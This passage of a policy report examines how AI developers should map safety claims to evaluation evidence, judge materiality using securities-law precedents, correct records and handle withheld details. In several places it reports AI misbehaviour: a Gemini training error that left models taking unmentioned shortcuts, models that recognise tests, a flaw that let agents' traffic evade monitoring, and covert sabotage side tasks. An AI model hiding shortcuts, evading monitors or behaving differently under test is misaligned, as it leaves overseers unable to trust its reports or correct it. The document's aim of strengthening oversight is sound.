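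The two results don't conflict, because a claim can be well supported even if an outsider can't reproduce it. Grading also takes judgement, and each audit has a single author. In the comparison of the three spring 2025 reports, by contrast, two analysts graded most tests independently, all three authors met to settle disagreements, and the companies were invited to object. Auditing several hundred claims this way would be more convincing, but much slower.

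### The virology scores for o3 and o1

In April 2025, OpenAI published results for its o3 model on 350 virology questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Models had to work out what had gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%.

SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested the two models this way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. A reader of the original report could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments. A map linking that conclusion to its evidence would have shown where it was weak.

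| Part of the map | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | o3 is no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments |
| Record for | Both models scored 59% when they had to pick one answer |
| Assumption | The test can still tell a stronger model from a weaker one |
| What would defeat the claim | A clear gap between the models on a harder version |
| Record against, available later | 44% for o3 and 35% for o1 when they had to find every correct answer |

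The assumption was doubtful even in April. Every model OpenAI plotted, including the older GPT-4o, had beaten the human average of 40%, so the test was already too easy to show that any of them lacked human-level ability. Equal scores also don't prove equal ability, because with 350 independent questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two scores of 59% is about ±7 points. The evidence supported only the claim that this test had found no difference and that a moderate one could still exist.

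The format may not have caused the change. The comparison suggests that the easier version may have become saturated, meaning that better models stop getting higher scores. But SecureBio ran the later test, and the questions in the final version were also slightly different. The 9-point gap is a little larger than chance would usually produce on a test of this size. In a later evaluation, SecureBio found that an unreleased model beat every other model it had tested on the same benchmark, so the benchmark could still distinguish models after o3.

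OpenAI named the answer format but failed to explain how it might affect the comparison. In the same report, it did explain this for its open-ended version of ProtocolQA, another laboratory test. The recommendation didn't exist yet, however, and OpenAI didn't rely on this test to declare o3 safe. It concluded that several of its biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

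The two tests also show why a map must be able to include conflicting records. All the models OpenAI tested beat the human average on the virology questions, but none of the o3 and o4-mini models reached the experts' consensus score of 54% on the open-ended ProtocolQA. The first result alone would support a claim that the models can match people at laboratory troubleshooting, while the second alone would support the opposite claim.

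### How a complete map can still mislead

A developer can fill in every cell of the table and still have a bad argument. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. The table can make this problem worse, because a weak assumption takes up as much space as a strong one and a long chain of reasoning looks thorough. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the image of a bridge to show that one failed step can bring down the conclusion even if all the others hold.

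Putting rough probabilities on the assumptions can expose the problem. Suppose that a claim needs four independent assumptions to hold, and the developer is 90% confident in each. Its confidence in all four together should be only

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as simply true or false, but they suggest adding probabilities in future work. The numbers would be guesses, and a developer could inflate them. They would still show readers which assumption the developer trusts least, which is where a critic should start.

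Adding more tests may not help if they share a flaw. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the staff's elicitation is too weak for any of the tests to work, and the errors are otherwise independent. Each test still misses the ability 20% of the time overall, but all three miss it about 10% of the time. The map should therefore mark assumptions that several tests share, such as relying on the same elicitation team, scaffold or automatic grader.

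There is no agreed way to combine results of different quality, and the framework in *Measurement to Meaning* leaves the question open. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats a claim as speculative if the study behind it is insufficient on any one of three forms of validity, however well the study does on the other two. This strict rule stops a study's strengths from hiding a fatal weakness, but the paper acknowledges that it can throw away useful information, because a flawed study may still point in the right direction.

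*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) puts ten models' results on seven indicators onto a common scale. It estimates 13 of the 70 entries and warns that a common scale doesn't make the underlying tests equivalent. A developer that supports a claim with an averaged score like this would need to show readers which parts it measured and which it estimated.

The most dangerous mistake for safety claims is to treat a failure to find a problem as proof that there isn't one. Feakins and colleagues argue that much work on AI safety cases makes this mistake by presenting a model as safe because its developer found nothing wrong just before release. Aircraft engineers test their engines too, but their case for safety also depends on decisions they made throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues hold that a safety case continues until the system is retired, and they reject Bowen and colleagues' description of it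 as one convincing argument after which testing can stop.

Passing a test is less reassuring the more often a dangerous model would also pass. Suppose that before the test, the developer sees a 30% chance that its model has reached the level of concern, and that a model below that level passes 95% of the time.

| Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that the model is dangerous after it passes |
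|---|---|
| 5% (strong elicitation) | about 2% |
| 50% (weak elicitation) | about 18% |

The score could be the same in both rows. Only the assumption about elicitation differs, so a reader who doesn't know how good the elicitation was can't tell whether the pass means much.

In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking challenges when given 12 attempts at each. OpenAI judged this insufficient for its "High" threshold, but warned that such scores are probably lower bounds, because better elicitation could raise them substantially. A lower bound can show that a model has an ability, but to show that the model lacks it, a developer also needs evidence of how much higher the score could go. As further evidence, OpenAI found that neither o3 nor o4-mini could break through either of two simulated networks unaided. Both models succeeded when testers supplied part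 of the solution as code, so the claim that they can't carry out such attacks depends on what help an attacker already has.

The same problem arose in social science with the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. The best score on any outcome was 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that concluding from such scores that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable also requires ruling out other explanations, such as too few families in the data or important facts missing from the survey. For an AI developer, the equivalent explanations are too few tasks, the wrong tools and too little time.

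### The map for the invented example

The developer in the invented example can now test its draft claim against its records. All the entries are invented.

| Part of the map | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim in the draft | The model is below the level of cyberattack capability that requires stronger safeguards |
| Scope | The exact checkpoint planned for release, with safeguards off; an attacker with basic programming skills |
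| Records for | The model solved 44% of the 200 tasks, below the 50% limit; its average success rate on a single attempt was 19% |
| Records against | The upper end of the 95% interval is 50.9%, above the limit; 310 of the 2,000 attempts ran out of time or tokens |
| Assumptions | A model at the level of concern would solve at least half of the tasks; the tasks resemble the attacks in the threat scenario; an attacker could not get much more out of the model than staff did |
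| What would defeat the claim | An interval that reaches 50%; a score above the limit with a larger budget; a study in which the model makes novices as effective as trained attackers |
| Outcome | Defeated under the declared rule |

The developer has to withdraw the claim. It can't use the 31% result instead, because that came from the run with safeguards on. The map also shows a gap that a pass would not have filled. The developer has no human baseline, so only its staff's judgement connects the 50% limit to the level of concern. Giving the tasks to novices and trained security staff would help to fill this gap, whether or not the developer repeats the test.

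Some narrower claims survive.

| Draft wording | What the records show | Wording they support |
|---|---|---|
| "The model does not pose a serious cyber risk, even without safeguards" | 88 of 200 tasks solved; declared rule not met | "With safeguards off and ten attempts per task, the model solved 44% of our 200 tasks. This did not meet our standard for concluding that it is below the level of concern." |
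| "Our safeguards greatly reduce the risk" | 31% with safeguards on and 44% with them off, but with different elicitation | "With safeguards on and default settings, the model solved 31% of the tasks. We have not measured how much of the difference from 44% is due to the safeguards." |
| "Independent experts have confirmed that the model is safe" | An outside company completed a test, but its results are withheld | "An outside company also tested the model. We have not published its results." |
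| No claim in the draft | The previous model solved 54 tasks under the same conditions, compared with 88 | "The model solved 17 percentage points more of the tasks than our previous model." |

The developer had no reason to volunteer the last of these claims, although it is better supported than anything in the draft. The 17-point gap is well outside the margin of error of about 9 points, and both models were tested under the same conditions. If the developer maps only the sentences it has already written to evidence, it will miss findings like this one, so it should also check what each of its records supports.

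## Deciding which results and changes are material

A developer that has mapped its claims to its evidence must still decide which results, omissions and later changes readers need to know about. A materiality threshold is the rule for deciding this. The EU Code and the American state laws use the word "material" without defining it, but American courts and regulators have spent fifty years working out what it means for companies that sell shares.

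### What "material" means in securities law

The leading case on materiality is TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), which FindLaw reproduces. National Industries owned 34% of TSC and wanted to acquire all its assets. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal, and a shareholder sued because the statement left out facts about it. A lower court found for the shareholder and defined material facts as all facts a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important.

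The Supreme Court thought this bar was too low, because managers who feared being sued over any omission would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". Under the Court's test, a missing fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would find it important when voting. In other words, the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The shareholder doesn't have to show that disclosing the fact would have changed anyone's vote.

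Whether a fact is material depends on the total mix of information available, so the same fact can be material in one document and immaterial in another. The statement to TSC's shareholders didn't mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. But it did disclose that National owned 34% of TSC and that five of TSC's ten directors were National's nominees, so the Court would not call the omission obviously material.

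The case also involved an unstated assumption behind a number. The statement cited a bank's opinion that shareholders would get a substantial premium over the market price. Part of the payment was in warrants (rights to buy shares), which traded at $5.25 but which the bank had valued at about $3.50. The lower court calculated that using the bank's value cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%. The companies replied that TSC's share price had already risen because of the deal, and the Supreme Court declined to rule the omission material without a trial. A developer that reports a score without the number of attempts behind it leaves readers with a similar problem.

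In *Basic v Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered when an uncertain event is material. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although its officers had been discussing a merger with another company since 1976. Basic argued that such talks don't become material until the companies agree on price and structure. The Court disagreed and held that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its magnitude. A takeover matters so much to a small company that talks about one can be material even when they will probably fail.

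The Court gave no formula, but expected losses illustrate the idea. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million, ten times that of a 50% chance of losing $2 million. Similarly, readers may need to know that a model completes a step of a serious attack once in 50 attempts, even though it may not be much use to an attacker yet.

In Basic's case, the Court also held that a company's reasons for keeping talks secret do not affect whether the talks are material to investors. By the same reasoning, a developer with a good reason to hide a dangerous result should mark it as withheld in its inventory rather than call it immaterial.

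The fraud rule in this case forbids misleading statements but doesn't require companies to publish every material fact, so a company can limit what it has to disclose by saying less. A developer under the same rule could avoid most disclosure by making no claims about cyberattacks. A disclosure standard therefore needs a duty to publish as well as a definition of what is material.

### The 5% rule and its limits

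Many accountants had come to treat an error below 5% as immaterial. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share markets, addressed this practice in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), or SAB 99. The bulletin describes a company that overstates its net income by 4% and concludes that it has nothing to correct. The SEC's staff accept 5% as a first step, but not as a substitute for considering all the circumstances. They list nine factors that could make a smaller error material, several of which have close equivalents in AI evaluation.

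| Factor in SAB 99 | Possible equivalent in an evaluation |
|---|---|
| The error hides a change in a trend | A new prompt format hides a rise in hacking ability between versions |
| It turns a loss into a profit | It turns a failed pass mark into a pass |
| It affects compliance with regulations | It moves the model into a lower risk tier |
| It concerns a part of the business that managers have called important | It concerns a test that the developer cites as its main evidence |
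| It increases managers' pay | Staff get a bonus if the model passes |

SAB 99 also warns companies not to assume that small deliberate errors are immaterial. Managers who adjust their company's earnings by 4% presumably do so because they expect investors to care about the difference.

The bulletin is staff guidance, not law, and covers financial statements. According to a note in the Federal Register version (1999), it isn't definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts. In Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024), experts who spoke to an SEC advisory committee 25 years after the bulletin's publication say it has lasted well within accounting. The article also suggests that people may need better training in applying it.

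### Investors and people exposed to a risk

Securities law defines materiality by what matters to investors, but an AI model can endanger people who own no shares in its developer. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July, separates financial materiality from impact materiality. Information is financially material if it could influence investors and lenders. Impact materiality concerns effects on people, society and the environment, and governments, academics and civil society groups are among those who need this information. The same result can be material in one sense but not the other, as in these invented cases.

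| Result | Important to investors? | Important to people exposed to the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| The model falls behind a rival on a coding benchmark | Yes, if customers may leave | No |
| The model gives novices more help with a biological weapon, but sales are unaffected | Perhaps not, unless regulators respond | Yes |
| The model fails a pass mark and needs stronger safeguards before release | Yes, because of the cost and delay | Yes |
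| A translation score was wrong by 0.2 points | No | No |

Partnership on AI suggests judging an impact's severity by how many people it affects, how grave it is, and whether anyone can repair the damage. The weapons result in the table could be severe by all three measures before it costs the developer anything.

Investors and the public often want the same facts, because harm to the public can lead to lawsuits and regulation. But this link is weak when victims can't trace the harm to a particular model, or when the damage would far exceed what the developer could pay. A standard that considered only investors would therefore miss some of the worst risks.

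The two groups also read different documents. A Partnership on AI table lists safety researchers, regulators, insurers and business customers as primary audiences for model reports. Investors also use model reports, but they are a primary audience for SEC filings, which are of limited use to safety researchers. A developer can't assume that a fact disclosed in one document has reached the readers of the other.

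The draft adds no new reporting requirements. It tells companies to apply existing definitions of materiality and to disregard any requirement in a reporting standard that would produce immaterial information. This is sensible advice for a long corporate report, but in an evaluation inventory it would let a developer leave out the tests it considers unimportant, and readers couldn't tell what was missing. The developer should list every test and use materiality to decide which results to report in full and which to put at the front.

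### Bringing evaluation results into SEC filings

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that public companies disclose AI incidents the way they disclose cyberattacks. Under a 2023 SEC rule, a public company that suffers a material cyberattack must report it within four business days on Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular reports. Its annual report, Form 10-K, must also describe how it manages cyber risks. Strauss and colleagues want an equivalent 8-K item for AI, a standing AI section in the 10-K, and SEC guidance with examples of what counts as material. Their examples include major outages, model failures that misprice loans, and important changes to safety guardrails.

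Researchers collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025. They used a language model to classify the filings that contained enough text, and about two-thirds were positive in tone. The filings mostly concerned commercial deals and financial results, and rarely mentioned safety. Positive news isn't necessarily misleading, and an automatic classifier will make some mistakes, but the pattern suggests that companies left to themselves use these forms mainly to announce good news.

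The proposed trigger for disclosure is a meaningful effect on a company's operations, customers, compliance or finances. Strauss and colleagues prefer this to thresholds based on a model's technical capability because courts and investors already understand business effects. But this trigger could delay the disclosure of serious risks. A test showing that a model can find serious flaws in power-grid software may have no business effect until someone uses the model to attack a grid, and people exposed to that risk would want the result before then.

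Strauss and colleagues also proposed making it harder for large companies to stay private, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private at the time and exempt from regular SEC reporting. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares, and warned in its prospectus that its models may recognise when they are being tested.

A general warning like this may not be enough if the company already has specific evidence. In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court case, investors sued Matrixx, the maker of Zicam, a cold remedy that allegedly provided about 70% of its sales. They alleged that the company had received reports of users losing their sense of smell. Its quarterly filing warned that product liability claims could harm the business, but didn't mention that two people had already sued over this. By analogy, a developer that has measured how often its model recognises tests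 should consider giving investors the figure as well as warning that this may happen.

### Three thresholds applied to one result

A developer could decide whether a difference is material by its size, its statistical significance or its effect on a decision. In the invented example, suppose some customers have been using an earlier checkpoint of the new model as a preview. After the main run, the developer tests that checkpoint on the same 200 tasks, with safeguards off and the same elicitation. It solves 76 (38%), compared with 88 (44%) for the release version. The developer has to decide whether to tell customers about the 6-point rise.

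If the developer wants a fixed threshold, it could use the one in Evaluation Cards, which flags scores that differ by more than 5% of the scale. The 6-point rise exceeds that threshold.

To test for statistical significance, the developer can use the average score of the two checkpoints, *p* = 0.41:

*z* = (0.44 − 0.38) / √(2 × 0.41 × 0.59 / 200) ≈ 1.22

The usual threshold is 1.96. If the checkpoints were equally capable, a gap this large would appear about 22% of the time, so the rise is not statistically significant.

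To assess the effect on a decision, the developer applies its declared rule that the upper end of the 95% interval must be below 50%. The preview checkpoint would have passed, with an interval of 31.3% to 44.7%, but the release version fails, with an interval of 37.1% to 50.9%.

| Threshold | Calculation | Is the rise material? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed difference | 6 points, against a limit of 5 | Yes |
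| Statistical significance | *z* ≈ 1.22, against 1.96 | No |
| Effect on a decision | Upper end of the interval moves from 44.7% to 50.9%, across the 50% limit | Yes |

The developer should tell its customers. The rise might be luck, but the evidence that let the developer call the preview checkpoint safe enough doesn't exist for the release version. This resembles SAB 99's example of an error that turns a loss into a profit.

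A fixed threshold for material differences, such as 5 points, is easy to apply but doesn't account for the number of tasks in the test. If two equally capable models that each solve 41% of tasks on average attempted separate sets of 200, their scores would differ by more than 5 points about three times in ten. With 10,000 tasks each, a 2-point difference would almost certainly be real but would fall below the threshold.

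Whether a gap between two models is statistically significant depends partly on the number of tasks. With 10,000 tasks per model, a trivial gap of about 1.4 points is significant, while with 50 tasks per model the gap has to reach about 19 points. A developer that had to disclose only significant changes could therefore avoid disclosure by running small tests.

The choice of statistical test matters too. The formula above treats the two sets of tasks as separate, but both checkpoints attempted the same tasks, so the developer can look at which tasks changed. If the release version solves *b* tasks that the preview couldn't, and fails *c* tasks that the preview solved, then

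*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

The same 6-point rise can then be significant or not.

| Newly solved (*b*) | No longer solved (*c*) | *z* | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 3.46 | Yes |
| 20 | 8 | 2.27 | Yes |
| 40 | 28 | 1.46 | No |

As with the interval formula in its declaration, the developer should choose the test before it sees the results.

Matrixx argued to the Supreme Court that it didn't have to disclose the complaints about Zicam because their number wasn't statistically significant. The Court refused to make significance the legal threshold. vLex's *High Court Again Rejects Bright Line Rule For Pleading Materiality* quotes the Court's reasoning that significance is relevant but "not dispositive in every case", and that the source, content and context of the reports also count. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx*, the Court said investors might want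 to know about reports that could prompt regulators to act or lead to costly lawsuits, even if the reports aren't statistically significant. Matrixx's share price fell from $13.55 to $11.97 after a news agency reported that regulators were looking into the complaints.

The effect on a decision is the best of the three thresholds, but it also has gaps. Under the declared rule, a model passes if it solves 86 tasks and fails if it solves 87, so a difference of one task can be material while a much larger one is not. A model's score could rise from 20% to 42% without changing the outcome, and readers would certainly want to know that it had more than doubled. The test in the TSC case covers such a rise, because a fact can be important to a decision without reversing it.

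The thresholds work better together. Strauss and colleagues suggest that statistically significant changes in measures such as jailbreak rates (how often users get around a model's safeguards) should prompt a company to investigate but don't settle whether the changes are material. The developer could treat a 5-point difference the same way. Either would trigger a review of whether the change could affect a decision by someone who relies on the results.

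### Google's training error

An accident that Google described in October 2026 shows how misleading a single measure can be. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

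The rise in unmentioned shortcuts is 25.2 points, five times the fixed limit. It would also be statistically significant with only about 22 independent cases in each group. But both tests depend on which measure the developer chooses. If Google had published only the 61% fall, it would have reported a large, probably significant change, and readers would have concluded that the training had worked.

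Anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning to catch shortcuts would miss a larger share of them after this training. If a developer had claimed that a model was safe because its reasoning showed no sign of misconduct, an accident like this would undermine the assumption behind the claim. The developer would have to disclose the accident and review every result that depended on reading the reasoning, even if the model's benchmark scores stayed the same.

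An investor might reasonably consider the same accident unimportant unless it delayed a product or affected customers. Other developers and safety researchers have more reason to care, because they could make the same mistake in their own training. The accident would be material to them even if Google had discarded the affected model.

A developer also has to put material facts where readers will find them. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counts 217 pages in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and 14 in the model card. thezvi welcomes the length but complains that many scores came with no way to tell what they meant, and that Google compared Argon with different earlier models on different measures, so that Argon always won. If an omitted comparison would have reversed a conclusion, it was probably material. Partnership on AI's definition of material information covers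 obscuring a fact as well as omitting it, so putting an important result on page 180 of a report isn't enough.

### When to update a published result

A published result can become misleading because the model changes, someone finds an error, or an outsider gets a different result. The developer should respond differently in each case.

| Event | When it is material | What the developer should do |
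|---|---|---|
| New model version | The change could alter a result or an assumption behind a public claim | Run the test again, or state that the old result applies only to the old version |
| Scoring error | Correcting it would affect a claim, a decision or a published comparison | Correct the record and review every claim that uses it |
| Outside result | It counts against a published claim | Add it to the claim-to-evidence map and revise the claim if necessary |

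A developer that updates its model every few weeks can't repeat every test each time. It could run a smaller check first, but with 50 tasks and a score of 44%, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so a 10-point rise could easily go unnoticed. The developer should also repeat the full test after any change likely to affect the ability being tested, such as new training on computer code or access to new hacking tools.

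An outside result doesn't necessarily mean the original record was wrong. For example, OpenAI's original scores for o3 and o1 were still correct after SecureBio's harder virology test, but any claim that the two models were equally good would have needed revising.

Developers also need a deadline. The four business days that the SEC allows for reporting cyberattacks would be long enough to warn readers that a result is under review, but often too short to repeat the test, so a developer could publish a brief notice by the deadline and the corrected result later. The four days should start when staff learn of the problem. If they started when staff decided that the problem was material, the developer could delay disclosure by putting off that decision.

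### Correcting a permanent record

Accountants correct old figures in three ways, depending on whether the error was material. Acito, Burks and Johnson explain the differences between them in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*.

| Method | When a company uses it | What investors see |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | The error was material to an earlier period | Corrected accounts and an 8-K warning them not to rely on the old ones |
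| Revision | The error was immaterial in each earlier period, but correcting it all at once would distort the current one | Corrected earlier figures and a footnote, with no 8-K warning |
| Catch-up adjustment | The error is immaterial to both past and current periods | One correction in the current period's figures |

AI developers could use the first two. For a material error, a developer would publish a corrected record and put a warning beside every claim that cited the old record. For a minor error, a corrected record and a line in a change log would be enough. A catch-up adjustment has no sensible equivalent in AI evaluation, because adding two points to this year's score can't correct last year's.

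Nobody should overwrite the old record in either case, because readers need to see which figure the developer relied on when it made a decision. As with an amended declaration, the developer should publish a new record that contains the hash of the old one and the reason for the correction. Since the old file can't change, the index of records has to mark it as superseded and link to the new one.

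Suppose that, a few months after the main run in the invented example, an outside reviewer finds that the harness counted two failed exploits as successes. Removing them lowers the score by one percentage point, from 88 tasks to 86, or 43%. The upper end of the interval falls to 49.9%, so the model, which had failed, now passes.

The developer has an obvious motive to stop there, but it checks every attempt and finds three tasks that the model solved and the harness marked as failures. The final score is 89.

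| Field | Original record | Corrected record |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 88 of 200 (44%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
| 95% interval | 37.1–50.9% | 37.6–51.4% |
| Declared rule | Not met | Not met |
| Reason for correction | None | Two false successes removed and three missed successes added |
| Status in the index | Superseded | Current |

The score has changed by only half a point, but the harness made errors on five tasks. Under SAB 99, companies should consider each error separately as well as the total, and they can't cancel one material error with another in the opposite direction. The developer should therefore report all five errors. It should also check whether the same fault affected its other tests, where the errors might not cancel out.

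### How much discretion developers would have

The main objection to a flexible standard is that the developer applies it to itself. Evidence from accounting partly supports this objection. Acito and colleagues studied how companies explained their materiality judgements in response to 108 SEC letters about errors disclosed between 2009 and 2015. In most cases, managers called the error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings. In half of the explanations, at least one period's earnings were wrong by 23.7% or more.

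The SEC challenged about 16% of the explanations, and explicitly disputed the size of the error in only 6.4% of cases. Managers often argued that the error was a large percentage of earnings only because earnings had been unusually low in that period. Acito and colleagues compared earnings with other periods and found 17–26% of these arguments suspect, but the SEC challenged none of them.

Acito and colleagues found little evidence of strategic manipulation, and managers usually admitted the large percentages openly. The SEC tends to ask about difficult cases, so ordinary errors may be easier to judge. But these companies had auditors, detailed guidance and a regulator that could demand an explanation within ten days, while an AI developer deciding what to put in its model report often has none of these.

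The developer could reduce its discretion by declaring its materiality thresholds in advance, along with its pass mark. Partnership on AI's draft already suggests that companies consider disclosing which thresholds trigger public disclosure. In the invented example, the developer could commit to publishing an update whenever:

- a new result or correction moves the upper end of the interval across 50%, in either direction;
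- the score rises by at least 5 points from the last published score under the same conditions;
- it finds a scoring error in any run that supports a public claim;
- a credible outside result contradicts a public claim;
- anything else happens that a reasonable reader would consider important in deciding whether to rely on the results.

Anyone with the records can check whether the developer followed the first three. The last is needed because fixed rules always miss something. The Supreme Court said in Basic's case that any single test for materiality must be overinclusive or underinclusive. For example, none of the first four would have caught Google's training error if Google had discovered it before making any claim that depended on the model's reasoning.

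Developers can also avoid triggering a fixed threshold by staying just below it. For example, a developer could release a series of versions that each score 4 points higher than the last. The 5-point rule therefore compares each score with the last published score, not the previous version's, so two such rises would trigger an update. SAB 99 similarly warns that errors too small to matter in one year can add up to a material error over several years.

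Some discretion would remain, and the developer could make it easier to review by writing down its reasons for every borderline decision. Companies already do this when the SEC asks. The food company Sara Lee corrected $12 million of errors in 2009 and called them immaterial. When the SEC asked why, Sara Lee replied with 13 pages of analysis, which acknowledged that the effect on net income exceeded 5% in several fiscal periods. The SEC apparently accepted this explanation. It publishes such letters once it has resolved its questions, so investors can read the reasoning and disagree. A developer could likewise give an auditor its reasons for leaving something out, then publish them once the details are no longer sensitive.

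## Withholding dangerous or confidential details

A result can be material and still contain details that a developer shouldn't publish. In the invented example, outsiders would need the action log to check how the harness scored the model's 2,000 attempts, but the log contains working exploits. A disclosure standard has to let developers withhold such details without giving them a way to hide unfavorable results.

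ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance that Canada's AI safety institute issued in 2026, recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default. It advises them to decide deliberately what to withhold, and to publish anything else that would help readers assess the result.

### Reasons for withholding

| Reason | What the developer might withhold | What it can still publish |
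|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Questions and answers about making weapons; prompts that get around safeguards | Scores, how it built and checked the test, made-up examples |
| Leaks into training data | Most of the test questions | A few questions, a description of the rest, scores on both parts |
| Trade secrets | Training methods, scaffold code | Scores, safeguard settings, tools and limits |
| Security weaknesses | The steps for evading a monitoring system | That the weakness exists, how serious it is and whether staff have fixed it |
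| Personal data | Names in logs, details of people who took the test for comparison | Totals, how it recruited people, logs with the names replaced |

ISED suggests sharing the contents of dangerous datasets only with vetted recipients who need them. Even a summary can be risky, because an attacker might infer a jailbreak technique from a description of the test.

Publishing even harmless test questions is a problem, because later models may train on them. Holding back a few questions doesn't help much, since a developer can use the published ones to generate similar training data. ISED therefore thinks evaluators need to withhold a large proportion, though evaluators still disagree about how much.

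The withheld tasks also work as a control for contamination. Suppose an evaluator splits 200 tasks at random and publishes 100 of them, and a later model solves 70 of the published tasks and 55 of the withheld ones. Without contamination, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 3% of the time.

Trade secrets are different because the developer itself gains from keeping them. Scores and test conditions rarely reveal how a developer built its model, so the developer would need a strong reason to withhold the number of attempts or the safeguard setting.

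Evaluators can often summarize a security weakness without helping an attacker exploit it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. Changing one setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, which made monitoring much less likely. This description shows readers how fragile the system was but doesn't identify the setting.

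Personal data needs the most care when the group is small. If only five virologists took a test, publishing each one's score and employer could identify them.

Some reasons for withholding details expire sooner than others. A security weakness becomes much less sensitive once staff fix it, and the evaluator can publish test questions after retiring the test. Instructions for making a weapon may never be safe to publish.

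### Partial disclosure

A developer can disclose different amounts of detail to different audiences. ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public needs enough detail to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more under suitable controls, and the model's developer may need every detail to fix problems. There are four main ways to disclose part of the evidence.

| Option | What the public learns | Main weakness |
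|---|---|---|
| Redacted example | What a task looks like and roughly how hard it is | The developer may pick an unrepresentative task |
| Result given only as above or below a threshold | Whether the model passed | Readers can't see the margin or the trend |
| Full details to a government institute | That the institute has them, and its view if it publishes one | The public has to trust the institute |
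| Attestation by a third party | What someone independent thinks the withheld evidence shows | It depends on the third party's access and independence |

A threshold result can mislead if the developer chooses which number to compare with the threshold. In the invented example, the developer could truthfully say that its model scored below 50%, although the model failed the declared rule. A developer that publishes only a pass or fail should say whether the model met the declared rule.

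Evaluators rarely need to hide an exact score. An attacker learns little from being told that a model solved 44% of some secret tasks instead of "less than half", but readers need the exact figure to compare the model with the next one.

### What an attestation should say

McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard recommends an attestation for details too dangerous to publish. The developer omits the details from its model report, gives them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. STREAM flags the criteria most likely to need this. A developer may also use an attestation for any other detail if it reasonably believes that publishing the detail would not be in the public interest. Arguably, a detail wouldn't qualify just because it is a trade secret.

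A statement that someone has seen the evidence isn't very useful unless it also says what the evidence shows. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is a good example. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions the model takes by itself that help cause a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and judged its five redactions by four criteria.

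| Criterion | What METR considered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The nature and extent of the redactions | Five passages, four withheld as intellectual property and one for public safety |
| Justification | Whether the stated reasons were right | Mostly; one of the four was commercially sensitive but not intellectual property, and the safety label should also have mentioned operational security |
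| Balance | Whether Anthropic's interests outweighed the public's | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Whether the redactions affected METR's disagreements with the report | They had little influence on its conclusions |

METR had used the same criteria in 2025, when Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier report (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

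The criteria cover only the gaps that Anthropic marked. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not assess whether the answers belonged in the public report. Some answers changed METR's views. For example, the report said that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. An attestation should therefore also cover relevant evidence that the public report omits.

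The statement about withheld information can be short if little is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in one sentence that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

Withheld evidence made a clearer difference in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report covers the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with goals their developer did not intend. Anthropic judged this risk low as of July. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if a model did misbehave. The safeguards include monitoring models' behavior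 when staff use them internally.

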